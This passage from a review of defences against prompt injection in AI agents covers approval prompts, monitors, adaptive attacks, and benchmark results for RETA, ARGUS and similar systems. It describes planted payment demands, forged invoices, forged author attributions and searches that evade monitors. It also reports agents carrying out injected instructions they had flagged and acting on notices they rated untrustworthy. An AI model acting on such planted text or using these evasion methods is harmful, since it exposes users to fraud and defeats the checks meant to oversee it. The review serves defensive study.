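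The test started from known drift, so it does not show how the method would behave if the alarm were false or the detector supplied the wrong step. El Hamraoui and colleagues did not test recovery from write drift. Their method does not yet reverse any changes, even those it classifies as reversible.

### Confirmation outside the model's reach

A hijacked agent that writes its own approval request can describe a share purchase as a routine part of the market briefing. To prevent this, Unit 42 recommends that the software running the agent pause before any sensitive action and ask the user for approval. The request would appear in a fixed part of the application or come through a separate system, such as a push notification, so that the model cannot write its text.

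The prompt should take its details directly from the pending tool call. For the financial assistant, it would show the number of shares, the company, the price and the account. A user who had asked only for news would probably notice that something was wrong. The same prompt could have stopped the disclosure in Unit 42's other demonstration only if the software also treated sending the user's conversation to another agent as a sensitive action.

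Accurate details are not always enough for the user to spot an attack. If an attacker has replaced the account number on a bill, the prompt will show the false number, and few users know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. The prompt could help by also showing that the number came from a file and does not match any payee the user has paid before.

Unit 42 also recommends showing users the agent's tool calls, a live log of its activity and a sign when another agent has sent it instructions. It has not measured whether users would notice an attack this way. A user waiting for a news summary might not read a log as long as the one from Unit 42's information-stealing demonstration.

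### How repeated prompts weaken attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a habit of approving prompts automatically, which it calls "approval fatigue" and which OpenAI also warns about.

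In a test with 1,053 participants, only 143 (13.6%) blocked a dangerous command when asked to approve it, according to Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's results. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and participants in a study may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the decline during a session is hard to dismiss.

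Automatic decisions also cause false alarms. Claude Almanac puts the false-positive rate of the fast first stage of auto mode's classifier at about 8.5% on real traffic, before the second stage runs. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer found that auto mode had refused an action in about 10% of his team's sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but doesn't report how many refusals were correct.

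Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of single prompts, and concludes that people read plans more carefully. Another explanation is that a plan gives users more to disagree with, even when nothing in it is dangerous. Still, if users approved a plan at the start, an operator could reserve later prompts for consequential actions outside the plan, and users would see fewer prompts.

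## How monitors fare against attacks written to look on-topic

An on-topic attack is an injected instruction or false statement that appears to belong to the user's task. If a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, a planted request for her password stands out, but a planted demand for another payment may not. Many of AgentDojo's attacks stand out like the password request, so a monitor that scores well against them may do worse against on-topic attacks.

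On-topic attacks differ from adaptive attacks, which an attacker repeatedly revises based on how the defended system responds. An attacker can write an on-topic attack in one attempt, and adaptive revision may produce text unrelated to the task. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately, so a monitor's good result against one is weak evidence of how it will perform against the other.

### What the attacker controls

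A monitor is harder to fool if it relies on evidence that the attacker can't alter.

| Monitor | Evidence it uses | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Text scanners such as PIGuard | The wording of the incoming text | All of it |
| Detectors that read attention or activations | The model's internal response to that text | The text, and through it the response, though less predictably |
| Topic and similarity checks | The subject of a message, compared with the task anchor | The message but not the anchor |
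| Groundedness checkers | The claims in an answer and the passages behind them | Any passage the attacker has planted |
| Task Shield and AlignmentCheck | The user's request, the proposed action and the conversation so far | Outside text in the conversation, which may also shape the agent's stated reasons |
| MELON and AttriGuard | Whether the agent takes the same action in a second run | The outside text, which both runs read in some form |
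| PlanGuard, CaMeL and FIDES | The user's request and, in CaMeL and FIDES, the origin of each value | The values the agent finds on the way, but not the request or the recorded origins |

On-topic wording helps an attacker most against monitors that judge whether a text or action seems to fit the task. It helps least against CaMeL and FIDES, because their rules depend on where a value came from, not how relevant it looks.

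### Fixed and adaptive tests

Munirathinam reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) broke all eight published injection defences they tested, with attack success above 50%. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues obtained a similar result against twelve defences covering both jailbreaks and injections.

Munirathinam found the same sharp drop in detection in a small test. One of his detectors, which compares text with known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew its matching rules revised them. In another test, an attacker revised 20 attacks to evade his writing-style detector. All 20 got past that detector, but his full set of detectors caught all of them. This is some evidence for combining different kinds of detector, but the attacker had tried to evade only one of them.

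In June 2026, He et al., who developed RETA, ran a broader comparison of seven defences on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. The fixed test used five standard attacks on 420 cases. The adaptive test used six automated attackers on 40 cases. These attackers revised their injections based only on the agent's outward behaviour, including its tool calls and whether the attack had worked. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack against each defence.

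| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
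| Meta-SecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |

Averaged over the seven defences, the highest attack success rate on Qwen rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama it rose by 11.5 points. The three defences with the lowest rates against fixed attacks on Qwen (PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign) had three of the four largest increases. An operator choosing a defence for Llama from the fixed results would have picked PIGuard, which had the lowest rate. Against the best adaptive attack, PIGuard failed most completely and was no better than having no defence. Sandwiching, which repeats the trusted instruction, did not get worse on Llama and had the lowest rate against adaptive attacks.

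### How much the choice of cases matters

The two tests differed in their cases as well as in whether the attacker could revise. For each model in the adaptive test, He and colleagues chose from each workplace ten cases in which a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model. They preferred cases in which the agent could also finish the user's task. Attacks should succeed more often on such cases even without revision.

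This probably explains part of the gap, because the highest success rate against the undefended Qwen also rose, by 11.3 points. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the average success rate over all the attacks hardly changed for the undefended Qwen, at 33.3% in the fixed test and 32.1% in the adaptive test, while the average against the seven defences rose from about 13% to 24%. For Llama, the averages rose from 13.5% to 14.2% without a defence and from about 6% to 13% with one. The adaptive test therefore raised average success rates mainly where a defence was in place. Running the five fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of cases, but the published results do not include that comparison.

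Attack success also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, as it did in BrowseSafe++. The search that worked best in most of these tests allowed up to 200 injections per case, and the others with a reported limit allowed 80 or 260. Few real attackers would get that many attempts on one user's task, but an attacker who knows which defence an agent uses could run the search on a private copy and send only the injection that worked. AlignSentinel resisted attacks better in its own adaptive test, though possibly only because the search was short.

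### RETA and reasoning from the user's task

He et al. think most defences fail because they judge whether incoming text resembles or behaves like an injection, and an attacker can change those features while pursuing the same goal. The user's task stays the same however the attacker rewrites the text, so RETA trains the agent to reason from that task before each action.

Training against an automated attacker is not enough by itself, because the attacker tends to find one approach that works and repeat it. In a pilot, He and colleagues trained Qwen on attacks that turned out to mostly follow two templates. An unfamiliar kind of attack then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7% before the training.

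RETA therefore has two stages. In the first, an attacker model writes injections for an undefended copy of the agent. It earns a reward when an injection works and another when its strategy differs from those in a running catalogue of earlier strategies. In the second stage, the agent practises on the successful injections and earns rewards for three things:

- It does not carry out the attacker's task.
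- It completes the user's task.
- Its written reasoning identifies any text that tries to redirect it, and shows that its next tool calls follow from the user's task alone.

The third reward counts for less than the other two, so that the agent can't do well merely by describing an attack that it then carries out. This table shows averages over the six adaptive attackers:

| Measure | Qwen: no defence | Qwen: Meta-SecAlign | Qwen: RETA | Llama: no defence | Llama: Meta-SecAlign | Llama: RETA |
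|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack success | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |
| Utility under adaptive attack | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Utility without attack | 61.9% | 64.9% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.4% |

On Qwen, successful attacks fell from 30 out of 240 with Meta-SecAlign to 7 with RETA. On Llama, the difference was only three attacks, which could easily be due to chance. The most effective attacker succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%) against RETA on Qwen. With so few cases, the true rate for similar tasks could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

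Varied attacks and reasoning both seem to help. That same attacker succeeded against Qwen 50.0% of the time when the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone, 17.5% when they used the varied attacks, and 7.5% with the full method. All the training tasks came from AgentDyn's shopping, software and daily-life environments, so the agent had not trained on AgentDojo's workplaces.

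Utility without an attack barely fell overall, but on Qwen's travel tasks it dropped from 65% to 45%, a difference of four tasks. The reasoning also takes time, increasing the average Qwen run in the Slack workplace from 3.5 to 9.4 seconds.

### What two small models and six attackers leave open

Models with four or eight billion parameters often fail AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. A larger model may reason better about its task, but it may also be better at completing an attacker's. These results don't show which effect would be greater.

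The attackers were limited too. Three of the six use reinforcement learning, as does the attacker in RETA's own training, so RETA had already trained against something similar. Four of the six used attacker models with only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. No attackers were human, and none could read the model's internals. Each case was a single session, so the test did not cover attackers who steer a long conversation or plant something in memory for later.

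Among the remaining failures, He and colleagues found cases in which the agent stated that an instruction was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. In other cases, the agent refused to use information from a tool result even though the user's task needed it. The second problem comes from the standard RETA sets. If every tool call has to follow from the user's task alone, an agent that must read an account number from a bill cannot justify the payment.

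RETA's developers did not compare it with CaMeL and similar systems, partly because they knew of no test that would be fair to both. Such a test would need tasks that require the agent to use untrusted information and that allow attacks through the same information.

### AgentLure and context-dependent tasks

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, built a benchmark of this kind, called AgentLure. They call a task context-dependent if the right action depends on what the agent finds while working. If *q* is the user's request, *C* is what the agent has read and π is the agent's way of choosing, the right action is π(*q*, *C*). An attacker changes *C* to *C*′, and the attack succeeds if:

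π(*q*, *C*′) ≢ π(*q*, *C*)

The sign ≢ means that the two actions are not equivalent for the task. For example, a request to pay the latest electricity bill does not specify the amount or the account, so the agent has to look in the bill for instructions, and an attacker can add a demand for a second payment there.

AgentLure has ten such tasks in each of four environments: banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each task is paired with eight classes of attack, for a total of 320 cases. Some classes target the agent's choice of tool or the values it passes to the tool. Others target the conditions it believes to hold, its reasons for preferring an option or the order of its steps. The rest use its memory, its installed skills or a message from another agent. Four people who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the cases with help from AI tools. Two of the researchers then checked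 the cases and sent 23 back for revision.

Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the agent throughout. The ACE and DRIFT defences derive a plan from the user's request and check later tool calls against it.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Instruction to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
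| Sandwiching | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% |
| PIGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
| List of permitted tools | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

Marking the text as data did not reduce attack success, and the slight increases may be due to chance. MELON stopped nearly every attack, but it also prevented the agent from finishing many harmless tasks.

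### How ARGUS checks the evidence

ARGUS, the researchers' own defence, lets outside text determine an action only if the relevant part of that text has proper support. It keeps a graph that links each action to the text the agent had already read, and each new piece of text to the action that fetched it.

1. At the start, a language model derives three limits from the user's request. What the agent reads later may fill in details but may not change the kind of task, its scope or what the user has authorised.
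2. When a tool result arrives, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage that conflicts with the task is anomalous. If a passage appeals to a company policy, for instance, it counts as benign only if the agent has already consulted that policy and the policy supports it.
3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it.
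4. If an argument depends on an anomalous passage, another check determines whether the benign passages alone would support the same value.
5. A final check compares the whole action with the three limits. ARGUS either releases the action or blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

ARGUS allows the electricity bill payment because the amount due and the supplier's account come from benign passages. It blocks the second payment, which depends on a demand that nothing else supports. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages visible to the agent because deleting them had made the agent less useful.

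Most of the protection comes from the labels. Removing them raised attack success from 3.8% to 25.0%, whereas replacing the three limits with the user's original request raised it only to 8.1%. ARGUS therefore still depends heavily on a language model to judge text that an attacker may have written. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini for this, and a stronger model might do better.

Utility without an attack was measured on only 40 tasks, so the drop from 92.5% to 87.5% is a difference of two tasks. Under attack, ARGUS prevented most of the harm, but in at least 62% of runs the agent achieved neither the attacker's goal nor the user's, compared with at least 33% without a defence. The overall score that Weng and colleagues use to rank the defences combines attack success with utility in runs without an attack, so it doesn't reflect how often the user's task fails under attack.

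ARGUS was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. The people who had written the test cases received its full design, its prompts and a record of how it had handled each of their attacks, and then rewrote every attack. The attack success rate rose only to 5.9%. But each rewritten attack ran just once, so the writers could not keep revising it as the automated attackers did in the RETA study. Knowing the design did not make ARGUS easy to beat in one attempt, but the test did not measure how often attackers would succeed after a long search.

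Most of the increase came from messages between agents, where successful attacks rose from 1 to 6 out of 40. Agents normally say what the user wants when they hand over work, so a false account of the user's wishes is hard to tell from an ordinary handover.

### False facts without an instruction

One successful rewritten attack was a forged invoice. The attacker's account was the only one in the agent's evidence, so every link ARGUS checked was consistent. Weng and colleagues describe this as a limit of their approach, because ARGUS checks whether an action follows from a document but not whether the document is genuine.

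*Attacks by Content* (2025) names this wider class of attack, in which someone misleads an agent by giving it false or biased information or by omitting details. The attacker does not need to give the agent any instructions. For example, a user might tell the financial assistant to sell her shares in a chipmaker if the company loses a major customer, and an attacker might plant a news report falsely claiming that it has.

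The report is on topic and contains no command for a scanner to find. Task Shield would classify the sale as serving the user's goal. MELON's masked run would contain no instruction to sell, so it would produce no action matching the agent's. AttriGuard's rewritten report would still state the loss, and the agent would probably sell in the second run too. A groundedness checker would confirm that the source supports the claim. FIDES in its strict form would block the sale because the decision depends on untrusted data, but it would also block the sale if the report were true.

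Experiments in *Attacks by Content* confirm that language-model agents are vulnerable to such attacks and that automated fact-checking reduces the problem. Fact-checking suits claims about public events, such as the loss of a major customer, because other sources should report them too. It is much less useful for a supplier's new account number, which may appear in only one document. For such cases, Weng and colleagues suggest signed records, checks with the issuer and comparisons with earlier records.

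### Forged information about who said what

An attacker can also lie about where information came from. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues disguise untrusted text as data that an agent normally trusts, such as the name of a comment's author or the record of an earlier tool call. The user's instructions stay the same, but the agent acts on false information. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection* notes that the researchers present this as a weakness in how agents are built rather than a flaw in one product. The affected agents include Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

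In one demonstration, three coding agents ran a command because they falsely believed that a project's maintainer had recommended it. This kind of forgery is serious because operators often tell agents to trust only certain people. The agents asked the user for approval first, as they do by default, but the reasoning they displayed with the request repeated the false claim about the maintainer. Choi and colleagues expect that a user would probably believe the claim and approve.

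*Context as the Attack Surface*, by the security company Geordie AI, summarises how existing defences performed. It doesn't name the paper it is describing, but the details match. It reports that defences that used a language model as a classifier did worst. More than one attack in five got past the best set of limits on what the agent could do. One defence stopped every attack by tracking where each piece of data came from, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by more than half.

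That last result fits what CaMeL and FIDES showed on ordinary injections. A record of who wrote each piece of text protects an agent only if software keeps the record, because a model that infers the author from the text can be wrong. Geordie AI, which sells security for agents, recommends a third approach, which tracks how an agent's context changes and intervenes before the agent takes a harmful action. The company acknowledges that the researchers did not test it.

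### Acting on information the agent distrusts

An agent may act on a claim even when it suspects the claim is false. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a genuine one. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details and resembled common scams. The other 117 gave false schedules, locations or procedures. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendar entries.

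| Model | False notices acted on | False notices rated 3 or lower and acted on anyway | False notices acted on after a warning | Genuine notices acted on | Genuine notices acted on after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
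| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The third column is a share of the notices that the model had rated untrustworthy. Gemini was the only model that usually refused to act on notices it had rated untrustworthy. A general warning about misinformation helped four of the five models, but it also made Gemini refuse about half of the genuine notices. Qwen3-14B acted on almost all notices, regardless of how credible it had rated them.

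When the models were not asked for a rating first, they acted on 15 percentage points more of the false notices on average, and Gemini's rate rose from 29% to 48%. A test that asks an agent to rate a source before it acts may therefore make the agent look safer than it would be in ordinary use. Reminding the models of their own rating before they acted reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B.

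The notices included direct requests, so they did not test the effect of false facts alone. When Kanaan and colleagues removed the requests, the models acted less often on both false and genuine notices. The user had also asked for the action, so a monitor that compared it with the user's task would not have flagged it. To use the model's credibility ratings as a safeguard, an operator would have to let a low rating block the payment until someone had checked the notice with the organisation that supposedly sent it.
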